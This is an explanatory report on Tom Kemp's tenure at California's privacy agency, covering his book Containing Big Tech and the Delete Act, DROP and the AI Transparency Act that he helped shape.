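# Tom Kemp on privacy regulation, Big Tech and automated decision-making

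## Tom Kemp and California's privacy agency

Tom Kemp, a Silicon Valley entrepreneur and author, has run the California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA) since April 1, 2025, and leaves the post in December 2026. The agency, which took the public name CalPrivacy in November 2025, is the only one in the United States that works solely on enforcing privacy law. Before joining it, Kemp volunteered on the ballot campaign that created it, advised legislators on other technology laws, and wrote *Containing Big Tech* (2023), a book about the largest technology companies and what governments should do about them. As head of the agency, he has administered rules of the kind he had argued for.

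Kemp's first career was in computer security. He co-founded Centrify, which sold software for controlling who can log in to a company's systems, and was its chief executive. Centrify is now part of Delinea. Kemp was also an investor, and had supported several companies with data deletion services, according to *CPPA executive director offers window into agency's priorities*, an interview by the IAPP, the association for privacy professionals.

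In 2020 Kemp worked full time, unpaid, on the campaign for Proposition 24, the ballot measure that strengthened California's general privacy law. He later advised on the Delete Act, which covers data brokers, and the AI Transparency Act, which covers AI-generated content. CPPA's *California Privacy Protection Agency Names Tom Kemp as Executive Director* also credits him with advising on bills in Texas, Nebraska, Vermont, Washington, Illinois and Maryland. He explained the motive at a privacy conference in autumn 2025, covered in IAPP's *CPPA executive director discusses enforcement priorities*. He said voters had passed Proposition 24 with 9.3 million votes and then found their new rights very hard to use, because the law left them with the "chores" of going to every website and every data broker one at a time.

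### The law behind the agency

California's general privacy law is the California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018 (CCPA), the first comprehensive consumer privacy law in the country. It applies across industries, while older American privacy laws covered particular ones, such as health care or banking. The CCPA gives Californians rights against businesses that hold their personal information, which includes their browsing history, purchases and location, as well as a company's guesses about what they like.

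Californians can ask a business what information it has about them, where it got it and who else receives it. They can have the business correct mistakes, or delete what it collected from them, with exceptions for things like legal records and unfinished transactions. They can also tell it to stop selling the information and to limit its use of sensitive details such as health data or a precise location. The business can't punish them for any of this. According to CPPA's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, a business has 45 days to answer a request to know, correct or delete, which it can extend to 90 if it notifies the person, and 15 business days to act on an opt-out. People can also opt out through a browser setting called an opt-out preference signal, which tells each website not to sell or share their data. Businesses have to treat the signal as a valid request.

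The CCPA applies to a for-profit company that does business in California, handles residents' data and meets any one of these tests:

- gross annual revenue of at least $26.625 million in the preceding year;
- buying, selling or sharing the personal information of 100,000 or more California residents or households;
- earning at least half its annual revenue from selling or sharing Californians' personal information.

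The revenue figure looks odd because it is $25 million adjusted for inflation. The agency must repeat the adjustment every two years, according to the law firm Orrick (2024). The current figures date from January 2025, so the next change is due in January 2027.

Proposition 24 added the rights to correct data and to limit the use of sensitive data. It also extended the opt-out from selling to "sharing", which in the CCPA means passing data along so that advertisers can target people based on what they do across different companies' sites and apps. These changes took effect on January 1, 2023. The measure also changed which businesses the law covers. The second test used to start at 50,000 consumers, households or devices, according to the law firm Jackson Lewis. Proposition 24 doubled that threshold and stopped counting devices, so the law no longer covered some smaller companies. It also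 began counting revenue from sharing toward the third test, which extended the law to some advertising businesses.

Employees, job applicants and business contacts have had the same rights as customers under the law since the exemptions for their data expired at the end of 2022. Individuals can sue only over certain data breaches. If a company ignores a deletion request, the person can complain to CalPrivacy or the state attorney general, and those two offices decide whether to act.

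### Who decides

Proposition 24 also created the agency and put a five-member board in charge of it. The governor, the leader of the state senate and the speaker of the state assembly have all appointed current members. The chair, Jennifer Urban, teaches law at Berkeley. Another member, Alastair Mactaggart, wrote Proposition 24. Kemp, who reports to the board, volunteered for the measure in 2020.

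The board chooses the executive director by majority vote, according to the law firm Manatt's *California Privacy Update*. The board picked Kemp in March 2025, after the first director, Ashkan Soltani, resigned that January. The director and other executives run daily operations and, according to CalPrivacy, administer the policies the board sets.

A current rulemaking shows how the staff and board divide their work. In November 2026 the board met to consider draft changes to the rules on opt-out preference signals. CPPA's *Meeting Notice & Agenda* (2026) lists two staff lawyers to present the draft and the board as deciding whether to move it into formal rulemaking. On December 4 CalPrivacy (2026) opened the formal comment period, which runs to January 20, 2027. The draft would, among other things, require businesses to honor a signal before they start any tracking technology used to sell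 or share data. Enforcement is divided similarly. According to CalPrivacy's *Board decisions*, the Enforcement Division investigates and brings a case forward, and the board then reviews it and determines the outcome.

So the agency's rules are not Kemp's personal proposals. The agency began preliminary work on its rules for automated decisions in March 2024, a year before he arrived, though they came out under his directorship and on a subject he had written about. When Kemp explained the later changes to IAPP, he described them as the consensus of board meetings. *Containing Big Tech* is his argument as a private citizen and is not evidence of CalPrivacy's policy. His statements as director aren't rules, but they are official and show companies what the staff are focusing on.

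The director still has some influence over policy, since staff prepare much of what the board votes on. In autumn 2025 Kemp told IAPP that he and his staff would present the board with three proposed bills and changes to regulations in four areas. The meeting materials included a proposal to extend the right to delete to data that a business had obtained from third parties. California enacted such a law in September 2026. CalPrivacy's *California Expands Privacy Protections by Strengthening Deletion Rights* (2026) names Senator Josh Becker as the law's author and the agency as its sponsor. Appel (2026), in *New California law expands personal data deletion mandate for businesses*, reports that companies will soon have to delete data no matter who first collected it. It is unclear how much of the law is due to Kemp rather than to the board or Becker.

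### Fines and audits

CalPrivacy can fine a business up to $2,663 for each violation, or $7,988 if the data belongs to someone under 16. It shares enforcement with the attorney general. The agency brought its first CCPA enforcement action in March 2025, a few weeks before Kemp started, so nearly all of its fines under that law have come during his time as director.

On September 26, 2025, the board ordered Tractor Supply, a chain of stores for rural households, to pay $1.35 million and change its practices. In *CalPrivacy’s New Audits Division Launches Its First Sectoral Audit*, a bulletin from the law firm Skadden, Ridgway, Simon and colleagues (2026) describe a penalty of the same size against an unnamed national retailer. The violations included failing to tell consumers and job applicants about their privacy rights. Ridgway and colleagues add that, of the nearly two dozen states with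 comprehensive privacy laws, only California requires employers to extend these rights to workers.

The Federal Express case, which the agency announced on November 10, 2026, concerned online tracking. According to CalPrivacy's *Federal Express to Change Practices and Pay Close to $3 Million Fine* (2026), enforcement staff alleged that the company falsely stated that it did not sell or share personal information, when it took part in advertising that follows people across sites. The board's decision added that the company had failed to honor opt-out signals. Its web form for privacy requests did not cover trackers, and the cookie controls meant to cover them did not work properly. Federal Express agreed to settle for $2.975 million. Every quarter, it must also inventory its trackers and test that its opt-outs work, and it must review each new tracker before adding it. Those duties may well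 take up more of the company's attention than the fine, which equals the ordinary maximum penalty for about 1,100 violations.

It is the largest fine the agency has imposed on its own. In May 2026, CalPrivacy, the attorney general and several district attorneys jointly secured a larger civil penalty, $12.75 million, from General Motors over data from connected cars. A week after the Federal Express announcement, CalPrivacy announced another seven-figure fine in *Vehicle Rental Services Company Hertz to Pay $1.55 Million CCPA Fine* (2026).

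It is unclear whether the fines have changed how companies behave in general, and the evidence from the spring of 2026 is not encouraging. The Markup's *Websites break California privacy law at ‘industrial scale,’ survey finds* (2026) reports researchers' findings that companies including Google, Facebook and Microsoft were ignoring data controls that California law requires. The board's published decisions from the Tractor Supply order to the end of August 2026 cover twelve companies, none of them Google, Facebook or Microsoft. Nine of the twelve cases fell under the Delete Act, and the other three concerned Tractor Supply, Ford and a seller of tickets to high school sports. This is a surprising set of cases under a director who had written a book about containing Big Tech, though large cases take longer to build and the agency may have some under way.

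The agency's fines usually follow a complaint, but in February 2026 it set up an Audits Division that can inspect companies on its own initiative. Its first sector audit, which began in July, covers gig-economy platforms, such as apps for rides, deliveries and odd jobs. These companies collect drivers' and couriers' locations, performance figures and sometimes biometric data, and their software uses the data to assign work, set earnings and suspend accounts. The audit tests compliance with the right to know. Auditors will check whether platforms answer requests within the 45-day deadline, whether the answers are complete, and whether workers can use the process at all. According to Ridgway and colleagues, the auditors will request documents, interview staff and try out the platforms' procedures themselves.

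The audit focuses on this one right because, as chief auditor Sabrina Ross said in CalPrivacy's *California Privacy Protection Agency Launches First Sectoral Audit, Targets Gig Economy Platforms* (2026), "You cannot contest a decision made by an algorithm without the underlying data." A driver whose account the app has shut down, for example, needs that data to dispute the decision. Ross previously held senior privacy and policy roles at Uber and later at Meta. Kemp said that the audit responded to hundreds of consumer complaints. It will end in a public report on the sector, and the auditors can refer what they find to the Enforcement Division, so a company that cooperates may be providing evidence for a later case against it.

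### The departure

Kemp announced on November 24, 2026, that he was leaving. Smalley (2026) reports in *California privacy agency director Kemp to leave after two-year tenure* that his LinkedIn post focused on DROP, the state website that sends one deletion request to every registered data broker. More than 600,000 Californians now use it, and Kemp says their requests have led to an average of more than 200 deletions per user. He said he was proud that the agency had made it "significantly easier for Californians to exercise their privacy rights".

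Smalley's own list of what happened under him is longer: two new privacy laws the agency pushed for, its lobbying against federal preemption (federal law overriding state law), the Federal Express fine, and the rules on cybersecurity audits, risk assessments and automated decisions. The fine and the rules were formally the board's decisions, and the legislature passed the two laws.

Kemp starts a new job in January 2027 and has not disclosed what it is. News reports up to December 5, 2026, do not name a successor. Whoever the board chooses will have to deal with the comments on opt-out signals almost immediately. Businesses must comply with the rules on automated decisions by January 1, 2027.

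## The argument of "Containing Big Tech"

Kemp published *Containing Big Tech* in August 2023, about a year and a half before he took over the agency. The book is about Meta, Apple, Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Kemp accepts that their products improve people's lives, but he argues that the companies collect far more personal data than they need, use AI to profile people and steer their behavior, and dominate their markets so thoroughly that they face little pressure to stop. The book's eight chapters follow the order of this argument, with three on data, four on AI and one on competition. Each ends with a "road map" of remedies.

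### From data to market power

Many of these companies make their money from targeted advertising, so they have a financial incentive to learn as much as possible about everyone. In his summary of the book, Kemp compares the data people leave behind on websites, apps and connected devices to car exhaust. He says companies like Google and Meta know more about our location, searches and purchases than our friends and family do.

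Kemp uses abortion as an example of how this data can be used against people. In 2022 the Supreme Court overturned Roe v. Wade, which had protected abortion nationwide, and many states then banned it. In those states, a phone's location history or a search for abortion pills could help prosecutors show that someone had sought an abortion or helped with one. It is a good example because the companies had already stored the data to sell ads, and only the law had to change for prosecutors to use it this way.

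The clearest example of the second step concerns children. *Falling Down Rabbit Holes*, an excerpt from the book, describes how Wall Street Journal reporters set up a few dozen automated TikTok accounts that posed as users aged 13 to 15. TikTok's feed showed 569 videos about drug use to one account registered as a 13-year-old. Kemp wants autoplay, notifications and location tracking off by default for children, and a ban on ads targeted at them based on their behavior. He points to Britain's children's code as a sign that such rules work: YouTube has turned off autoplay for under-18s, and TikTok has stopped sending notifications to 13-to-15-year-olds after 9 p.m.

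The third step explains why people don't leave. A social network becomes more useful as more people join it, and someone who quits loses touch with friends who stay. Kemp adds that the big companies have bought or stifled competitors, and he repeats critics' charge that they copy products that sell well in their own stores. But TikTok, his example of a harmful feed, belongs to none of the five and grew by competing with them for users' attention. More competition might therefore give people more choice without making feeds less addictive, and the rules for children would still be necessary.

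### The AI chapter

Kemp has two main worries in Chapter 4, bias and exploitation. A system that scores loan applicants learns from past decisions. If lenders used to turn down people from certain neighborhoods, the system can learn to do the same, even without data on applicants' race. Kemp uses the term "digital redlining", after the old practice of refusing mortgages to whole neighborhoods, many of them Black.

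Kemp's *Hitting the Books* excerpt, which Engadget published on August 27, 2023, contains the chapter's "Road map to contain AI". Kemp discusses two sources of bias, the data sets and the people who design the systems. He quotes Timnit Gebru, founder of an independent AI research institute, who says that a more diverse data set alone would not fix the problem. He also quotes Olga Russakovsky, a Princeton computer scientist, who expects AI to become less biased as the people building it become more diverse. Kemp concludes that companies should hire more diverse design teams. This is the weakest of his proposals, since a diverse team can still train a system on skewed records.

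Kemp's main example of exploitative use is Meta, whose recommendation systems choose posts that keep people on its platforms. He also worries about automated decisions that people can't inspect or challenge.

The central measure in Kemp's road map is government oversight of AI. Gebru had suggested something like the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and Kemp gives the job to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency. Companies would send the FTC impact assessments for AI systems used in areas such as housing, employment and credit. Two bills in Congress at the time, the Algorithmic Accountability Act and the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, would have set this up. The plan only loosely resembles drug regulation, because a drug maker needs the FDA's approval before it can sell a new drug, while Kemp does not say that the FTC could keep an AI system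 off the market.

Kemp's proposals would also give people the right to find out when an automated system is involved in a decision about them, learn how it affected the outcome, and object. People could sue if an AI system harmed them, which goes further than the CCPA, a law that allows few private lawsuits. Websites with a lot of AI-generated text or images would carry something like a nutrition label, an idea close to the AI labeling law he later advised on.

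Kemp wants certifications for AI like those for accountants and financial audits, along with codes of conduct and industry standards. He welcomes the work on managing AI risks by the International Organization for Standardization and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

On competition, Kemp wants regulators to look harder at Big Tech's purchases of AI companies. He also wants the government to consider making companies open up their AI intellectual property. His model is a 1956 settlement that required Bell, the telephone monopoly, to license its patents to other businesses for free. Kemp says this led to the transistor, the solar cell and the laser, but Bell's researchers had invented the transistor in 1947 and demonstrated a practical solar cell in 1954. The settlement can't have produced those two inventions, but it could help other companies use them, which still supports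 his case.

The last measure is to prepare workers for automation through education and training. Kemp warns against retraining everyone as software developers, because many people lack the skill or interest and AI was already starting to automate programming.

In the road map, Kemp stresses the harms of biased and opaque decisions, exploitation, concentrated power and lost jobs. He does not discuss catastrophic risk from advanced AI there, but that omission is not evidence of what he thinks about it.

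### Did over-collection double identity theft?

Kemp blames over-collection of data for a rise in identity theft, citing an increase in reports to the FTC from 650,000 in 2019 to over 1.4 million in 2021. His figures match those in the FTC's *Consumer Sentinel Network Data Book 2021* (2022), which gives 650,523 and 1,434,676. But about 94% of the increase came in 2020, the first year of the pandemic, which suggests that something other than data collection caused much of it.

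Governments expanded unemployment benefits that year, and criminals claimed them in other people's names. In 2019 the FTC received 23,213 reports of identity theft involving government documents or benefits, according to ThirdAge's *Imposter Scams Lead List of Consumer Frauds*. In 2021 the FTC received 395,948. This category accounts for just under half of the increase Kemp cites, though the share is approximate because one report can cover several kinds of theft.

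Other relief programs added to the total. According to the FTC's *Identity Theft Awareness Week starts today*, reports of business and personal loan fraud rose from 43,920 in 2019 to 99,650 in 2020, and government relief loans accounted for much of the increase.

Over-collection may still have played a part, because a criminal needs someone's details to claim benefits in their name, and a data breach is one place to get them. The FTC's counts don't show where the details came from. The pandemic also can't explain why there were still 1,358,253 reports in 2025, according to Experian's *U.S. Fraud and Identity Theft Losses Topped $15.8 Billion In 2025*.

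A later breach better supports Kemp's argument against collecting so much data, though the company involved was not one of the five in the book. CalPrivacy's *H.R. 8413, The SECURE Data Act* (2026), a letter to Congress that Kemp signed as director, cites a breach at the data broker National Public Data that exposed 2.9 billion records, including the Social Security numbers of nearly every American.

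### Do feeds polarize people?

Kemp is more careful about polarization. He cites critics who claim that Meta's recommendation systems favor controversy, disinformation and extremism, and that users have become "measurably more polarized" as a result.

The best-known experiments on this, which academic researchers ran with Meta during the 2020 US election, were published in 2023, around the time of the book. In *Science*, Andrew Guess and colleagues reported on more than 20,000 users on each of Facebook and Instagram. For three months, they gave a random group a chronological feed instead of the algorithmic one. Those users spent less time on the platforms and saw more political content, but their polarization did not change measurably. In *Nature*, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues reported that cutting posts from like-minded sources by about a third for some of 23,377 Facebook users also had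 no measurable effect on polarization.

Newer experiments on X are less reassuring. In 2025, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues published one in *Science* that did not need the platform's cooperation. They recruited 1,256 people during the 2024 campaign and used a browser extension to move posts hostile to the other party up or down participants' feeds. After about ten days, people who saw fewer such posts felt roughly two points warmer toward the other party on a 100-point scale, while those who saw more felt colder by a similar amount.

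In a study published in *Nature* in 2026, Germain Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned nearly 5,000 American X users to an algorithmic or chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching the algorithm on moved people's opinions on several issues in a conservative direction, but switching it off did not move them back, partly because people kept following accounts the algorithm had led them to. Neither switch significantly changed how people felt about the other party.

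The 2023 results don't rule out that the algorithm made people more polarized. Guess and colleagues switched it off for people who had been using it for years, so they could have missed an effect that had already happened. Still, the critics claim much more than these experiments have found. Piccardi and colleagues showed that ranking can shift hostility a little over several days, but no experiment has shown that years of using Facebook made Americans more polarized.

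### Are they monopolies?

Kemp writes that the Big Tech firms have monopoly power over key digital markets. Two American courts have agreed about Google. In August 2024, Amit Mehta, a federal judge in Washington, ruled that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in internet search and search text advertising. In April 2025, Leonie Brinkema, a judge in Virginia, found that it had illegally monopolized two markets for the technology that websites use to sell ad space. The second ruling is especially relevant to the book because Kemp's argument about data begins with advertising.

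The FTC argued that Meta held a monopoly in social networking for friends and family after buying Instagram and WhatsApp. In November 2025 Judge James Boasberg ruled for Meta, finding that the FTC had not proved it currently held a monopoly, largely because people also spend their time on TikTok and YouTube. In January 2026 Google appealed the search ruling and the FTC appealed the Meta ruling.

Even where Google lost, the remedy was modest. In September 2025, Mehta declined to make Google sell its Chrome browser, but he barred exclusive distribution deals and ordered the company to share some search data with competitors. Kemp's claim holds for Google in particular markets, but it was too broad when applied to all five companies.

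### Who should write the rules

Kemp wants Congress to pass a comprehensive federal privacy law. He lists what it should include in an appendix to the book, and in the chapter on children he asks for a law that limits data collection to what a task requires. He also argues that companies will often apply a strict California rule nationwide, because it costs money to build a separate product for California. He calls this the "California effect".

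As director, Kemp spent part of 2026 trying to stop a federal privacy bill, the SECURE Data Act, which House Republicans introduced in April. It would give people in every state the right to correct and delete their data, and to opt out of its sale, targeted ads and some profiling. It would also override state laws related to its provisions. In a letter that month, CalPrivacy asked Congress instead for "a floor, not a ceiling", meaning minimum rights that states could add to.

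The two positions are compatible because a federal floor would give everyone the basic rights the book calls for and leave California's stronger ones in place. Kemp made much the same point in June in CalPrivacy's *The California Privacy Protection Agency Opposes Federal Legislation* (2026), saying that a strong federal law was "worth pursuing" but should not take away rights that tens of millions of people already rely on.

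There is some tension with Kemp's AI road map, because one of the two bills he relied on there, the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, would have overridden state privacy laws, with some exceptions. Kemp endorsed the FTC's role under that bill, which did not commit him to the rest of it.

The agency objects to several provisions of the SECURE Data Act. The bill would order a three-year study of opt-out preference signals instead of making businesses honor them. Companies could charge for or ignore a person's privacy requests after the first two in a year. They would also get 45 days to fix any violation, and California would lose DROP. The bill is stricter than California's law in one respect, because companies would need people's consent before processing sensitive data, while the CCPA only lets people limit its use.

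CalPrivacy also has an interest of its own, because only the FTC and state attorneys general could enforce the federal law. In May, Bloomberg Government's *California Agency Girds for Fight Over Federal Data Privacy Bill* (2026) described the agency as planning for its survival. But sixteen attorneys general, who would keep their enforcement role, also signed a letter against the bill in June.

Kemp sounds a little more flexible than his board. He told Bloomberg Government that meeting lawmakers might at least persuade them to "raise the ceiling a bit", though a ceiling would still be a problem. The board's chair, Jennifer Urban, said the agency could not support any law with a broad preemption provision.

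### The case for one national rule

Supporters of the bill first point to people who have no protection. Only 22 states have comprehensive privacy laws, Representative Gus Bilirakis said at a June hearing covered in Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026), so Americans' rights depend on where they live. A federal minimum that states could add to would also solve that problem, but companies operating nationally would still have to follow every state's additions and amendments. Ashli Watts of the Kentucky Chamber of Commerce told the same hearing that small businesses were struggling with the differences between state laws, according to IANS's *US privacy bill triggers clash over AI and data* (2026).

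A patchwork of state privacy laws could end up protecting the companies Kemp wants to contain, because Google can afford lawyers for dozens of different laws and a new competitor may not be able to. The CCPA exempts most small businesses, so this cost argument is weaker against California than it is in general. Kemp's "California effect" also means that Californians set rules for people in other states who can't vote there.

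The best reply is that federal law goes out of date. The main federal law on children's online privacy dates from 1998 and covers only children under 13, and Kemp notes that bills to extend it to teenagers had stalled by the end of 2022. If Congress bars states from passing stricter laws and then does nothing for twenty years, no state can fill the gaps.

In its letter, the agency also says that at least ten federal privacy laws, including those on medical records and video rentals, let states go further. It lists the Fair Credit Reporting Act too, a less convincing example because it bars state rules on several subjects. Still, a federal floor seems the better choice as long as Congress updates its privacy laws so rarely.

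### Where the federal proposals stand

As of early December 2026, Congress has not passed a law that generally overrides state privacy laws, or one that overrides state AI laws. Quinlan (2026), in *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026*, quotes an IAPP director who called the chance of a comprehensive privacy law this year "vanishingly small". Earlier attempts failed in 2022 and 2024, partly because lawmakers from California and other states opposed preemption. The SECURE Data Act will lapse with the current Congress in early January unless it passes first. Democrats, who criticized its preemption clause at the June hearing, will control the House in the next Congress.

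Most of the pressure on state AI laws has come from the executive branch. In November 2025 House leaders proposed adding a moratorium on state AI and automated decision-making laws to a defense bill, and a draft executive order against such laws circulated the same week. Kemp objected to both in a statement from CalPrivacy (2025), saying, "We cannot afford to press pause on privacy."

According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), an order President Trump signed on December 11, 2025 directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also cut off some federal broadband money to states whose AI laws the administration considers "onerous". In July 2026 the FTC sought comment on a policy statement under which federal rules could override a law like Colorado's AI Act. EPIC, a privacy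 group, says the FTC has no such authority. Colorado had already replaced its law with a weaker one in May, before any court ruled on lawsuits by the Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI.

The leading AI bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, is narrower. It would cover the largest developers and most advanced models, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill would set national standards for transparency, audits, incident reporting and assessments of catastrophic risk. States could not add new obligations on AI developers for transparency, audits or incident reporting. The bill would not affect state rules for businesses that only use AI, so California's rules on automated decisions would probably survive.

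An earlier draft, covered in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), would have put a time limit on preemption. On November 19, one of the bill's sponsors, Representative Lori Trahan, proposed "floor preemption", which would override only state laws that are less protective than the federal one. That is close to what Kemp has asked for on privacy. However, somebody would have to decide which law is more protective, and that won't always be obvious. For instance, the SECURE Data Act is stronger than California's law on consent for sensitive data but weaker on opt-out signals.

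## Two laws Kemp helped write: data brokers and AI-generated content

Before he held any official post, Kemp worked on two California laws that put parts of his book into practice. The Delete Act (2023) lets people make a single request for every registered data broker to delete their information. The AI Transparency Act (2024) makes AI companies label the images, video and audio their systems produce. Senator Josh Becker introduced both bills. Kemp advised on the first and, according to his website, proposed, co-drafted and testified for the second.

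### Why deleting data broker by broker fails

Data brokers sell information about people who have never dealt with them, so most people don't know which brokers have a file on them. More than 600 brokers have registered with the state. At ten minutes per deletion request, contacting 600 would take 100 hours, and any of them could buy the same data again a month later. Reporters also found 35 brokers whose deletion pages contained code to keep the pages out of Google's search results (Jackson, 2026, *California's Privacy Delete Button*).

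Even someone who contacted every broker had a weak legal claim, because the CCPA's right to delete didn't cover data from other sources, which is most of what brokers hold. The Delete Act extended the right to that data for brokers. Kemp compares it to the national Do Not Call registry, where people list their number once to opt out of telemarketing calls.

### How a request works

A Californian who wants data brokers to delete her data can use DROP, a state website. She first proves that she lives in California through a separate state system, the California Identity Gateway. According to CalPrivacy's *DROP FAQ* (2026), DROP keeps only the result of this check, so she has to enter some of the same details again. She gives her name, email address and phone number. She can add her phone's advertising ID or her car's identification number, because some brokers keep records by device or vehicle.

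DROP then hashes these details, turning each one into a scrambled code. The same email address always produces the same code, but nobody can easily work backwards from the code to the address. CalPrivacy's *DROP Update* (2026) explains that brokers download the lists of codes for the kinds of information they already hold. A broker with email addresses but no phone numbers, for example, takes only the email list. The broker hashes its own records in the same way and looks for identical codes. If it has no record of the woman in Fresno, it doesn't learn her email address from DROP.

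When a broker finds a match, it has to delete what it holds about her, with some exceptions. It can keep public records and anything she gave it directly. The broker reports one of five results for her request: deleted, exempt, opted out, record not found or pending. "Opted out" means the broker may keep the record but can't sell it. She may wait up to 90 days to see the results.

She only has to ask once, because since August 1, 2026, brokers have had to check DROP at least every 45 days and delete any new data they have acquired about the people on the list. Governor Newsom has since signed AB 883, which shortens the interval to 30 days, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026).

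The Delete Act sets a fine of $200 per request for each day that a broker fails to delete data as required. A broker that held data on 10,000 DROP users and ignored all their requests could owe $2 million a day. While the agency was still drafting the rules for DROP, Kemp warned companies that the fines might surprise them, the National Law Review reported.

### What the deletion figures show

Use of DROP has grown quickly. White reports in *CalPrivacy unpacks DROP updates on consumer participation, upcoming enforcement* that there were 18,000 requests in the first 48 hours and 242,000 by late February 2026, far more than the agency had expected. The total had passed 550,000 by the start of October and reached more than 600,000 in November, which is only about 1.5% of Californians.

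CalPrivacy reported that by early October, 99% of users had had data deleted by at least one broker, and 70% by 100 or more. Kemp later gave an average of more than 200 deletions per user. That is impressive for a few minutes' work, but it also means that about two thirds of the roughly 650 registered brokers deleted nothing for a typical user.

Many of those brokers probably had no data on the person, but the figures aren't enough to confirm that. A broker that knows the woman in Fresno only by an old email address will report "record not found", because a different address produces a different code. The average also doesn't show how much each broker deleted, or how often brokers collect data again after deleting it. For now the numbers depend on the brokers' own reports. Starting in 2028, every broker will have to undergo an independent audit every three years.

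DROP has little effect on the five companies in Kemp's book. Google and Meta get much of their data directly from their own users, and the law doesn't cover that data because it applies to companies with no direct relationship to the people concerned. DROP also doesn't send deletion requests to brokers that haven't registered.

### The industry's objections and the fines

The Association of National Advertisers and other trade groups fought the bill in 2023. They argued that businesses need brokers' data to find customers, and that small businesses need it most because they have little data of their own. The Consumer Data Industry Association, whose members include credit bureaus, warned that mass deletion would make fraud harder to detect.

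The law already addresses much of the fraud argument, because it exempts data covered by the federal laws on credit reports and financial records and lets brokers keep information they need for security. The point about small businesses is harder to answer. If a shop can no longer buy a list of likely customers, it may spend more on ads from Google or Meta, which would be an awkward result for Kemp, who wrote *Containing Big Tech*. With 1.5% of Californians signed up for DROP, the effect must be small so far, but it would grow as more people joined.

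Most of the agency's cases against brokers have been about failing to register, which carries a fine of $200 a day. In December 2025 the board fined S&P Global, the financial data company, $62,600 for 313 days, a trivial sum for a company with annual revenue of more than $14 billion. In the same month it fined Datamasters, a small Texas reseller that had sold lists of people with conditions such as Alzheimer's disease and drug addiction, $45,000. The board also barred Datamasters from selling Californians' personal information, which probably matters more than the fine.

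The cases continued in 2026. Law360's *Calif. Agency Reveals 1st Privacy Action Against Data Broker* describes an August settlement with an Iowa company that allegedly failed to register and demanded unnecessary information from people who wanted to opt out. In September a Virginia broker agreed to pay $36,400 for registering late and promised to honor DROP requests, according to Law360's *Calif. Privacy Agency Keeps Regulatory Heat On Data Brokers*.

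Though small, these fines may have led more brokers to register. The register had 535 brokers in late 2025, according to *California Readies Landmark Privacy Platform Empowering Consumers to Delete Personal Data*, and more than 650 by October 2026. But some of the newcomers may be new businesses, or may have registered because DROP was about to start. The board's published decisions up to the end of August include none of the much larger fines for ignoring deletion requests, because the first 45-day cycle didn't end until mid-September.

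### Signals, deletion and the sale of sensitive data

The California Opt Me Out Act (AB 566) will let people opt out across websites with a single action. From January 1, 2027, companies that make web browsers must include a setting that sends an opt-out preference signal. Some browsers, such as Firefox and Brave, already have one, but Chrome users have needed an extension. CalPrivacy sponsored the law, and its *Annual Report 2025* lists it among the year's milestones.

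The signal reaches companies that DROP misses, including Google and Meta when they sell or share data. But it doesn't delete anything, and it only works if websites obey it. The Federal Express case and the spring 2026 survey of websites suggest that many don't. In December, CalPrivacy released draft rules meant to remove some excuses for ignoring the signal. They would expressly recognize Global Privacy Control, the best-known signal, and clarify how a signal applies to profiles without names. They also address cookie syncing, in which companies match their separate tracking IDs for the same person.

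SB 923, the September 2026 deletion law, expands what an ordinary business must delete when a customer asks. For example, a retailer might have a customer's purchase records and buy an estimate of her income from a broker. Under the CCPA, it could keep the estimate after she asked for deletion. From January 1, 2027, it will have to delete both. The retailer may keep her on a suppression list so that it can recognize and remove her data if it buys another file that includes her. CalPrivacy argues that the law adds no new burden for companies that already delete such data in Delaware, Indiana, Maryland and New Jersey. Customers will still have to contact each business separately, but online-only companies will have to offer a web form or portal as well as an email address.

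Brokers can still sell sensitive information about people who take no action to stop them. In September 2026 Newsom vetoed AB 1542, which would have banned the sale and sharing of sensitive personal data. He supported its aim but called the ban "a step too far", according to Legal 500's *California's Fall 2026 Privacy Roundup* (2026). Consumer Reports' *California governor vetoes bill banning the sale of sensitive consumer data* calls the veto "a gift to data brokers, scammers, and spammy marketers". It notes that Connecticut, Delaware, New Jersey and Virginia banned or heavily restricted the sale of some sensitive data in 2026, as Maryland and Oregon had done earlier.

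A ban would have protected people who never opt out, which DROP and browser signals can't do. Kemp's approach makes opting out much easier, but a person with dementia on a marketing list is unlikely to make even one request. For data that sensitive, a ban seems better.

### What the AI Transparency Act requires

The second law Kemp helped write responds to the convincing fake photos, videos and voices that AI can produce cheaply. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024), an analysis written for legislators, describes how a company's Hong Kong office lost $25.6 million after an employee joined a video call on which everyone else, including the chief financial officer, was a deepfake.

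The committee imagined a three-step solution in which AI companies would label what their systems make, cameras would label real recordings, and social media platforms would show people the labels. The 2024 law, SB 942, addressed the first step. It applied to anyone who produced a generative AI system that was open to the public in California and had more than a million monthly users.

These companies had to put a hidden label in every image, video and audio clip. The label had to include the company's name, the system and its version, the time and date, and a unique identifier, or link to a web page with those details. Users could also add a visible label. Each company had to offer a free tool that let anyone upload a file or paste a link to check whether that company's system had made or altered it. The tool was not allowed to reveal personal information found in the file.

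The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a new violation. A single violation that lasted a year would cost about $1.8 million, which the largest AI companies could easily afford. The attorney general, city attorneys and county counsels enforce the law. CalPrivacy does not enforce it, so Kemp has had no official role in applying it.

The law doesn't cover text, although Kemp's book had called for labeling it and an earlier version of the bill included it. In the letter *SB 942 (Becker)* (2024), TechNet and three other business groups called the text requirement nearly impossible to comply with. The committee agreed that labeling text wasn't yet feasible at scale. Text is harder to label than an image because a paragraph has few places to hide a pattern, compared with an image's millions of pixels, and anyone can reword it. The omission was reasonable in 2024, but it means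 the law doesn't cover AI-written scam emails and fake reviews.

### Later changes to the law

The legislature has changed the law twice. In October 2025 Newsom signed AB 853, which delayed the start from January 1 to August 2, 2026, according to Orrick's *California delays its AI Transparency Act and passes new content laws* (2025). The new date matched the start of the European Union's labeling rules. AB 853 also added the committee's other two steps. Large platforms must let users see the origin information in AI-generated content from January 1, 2027, and makers of phones and cameras have duties from 2028.

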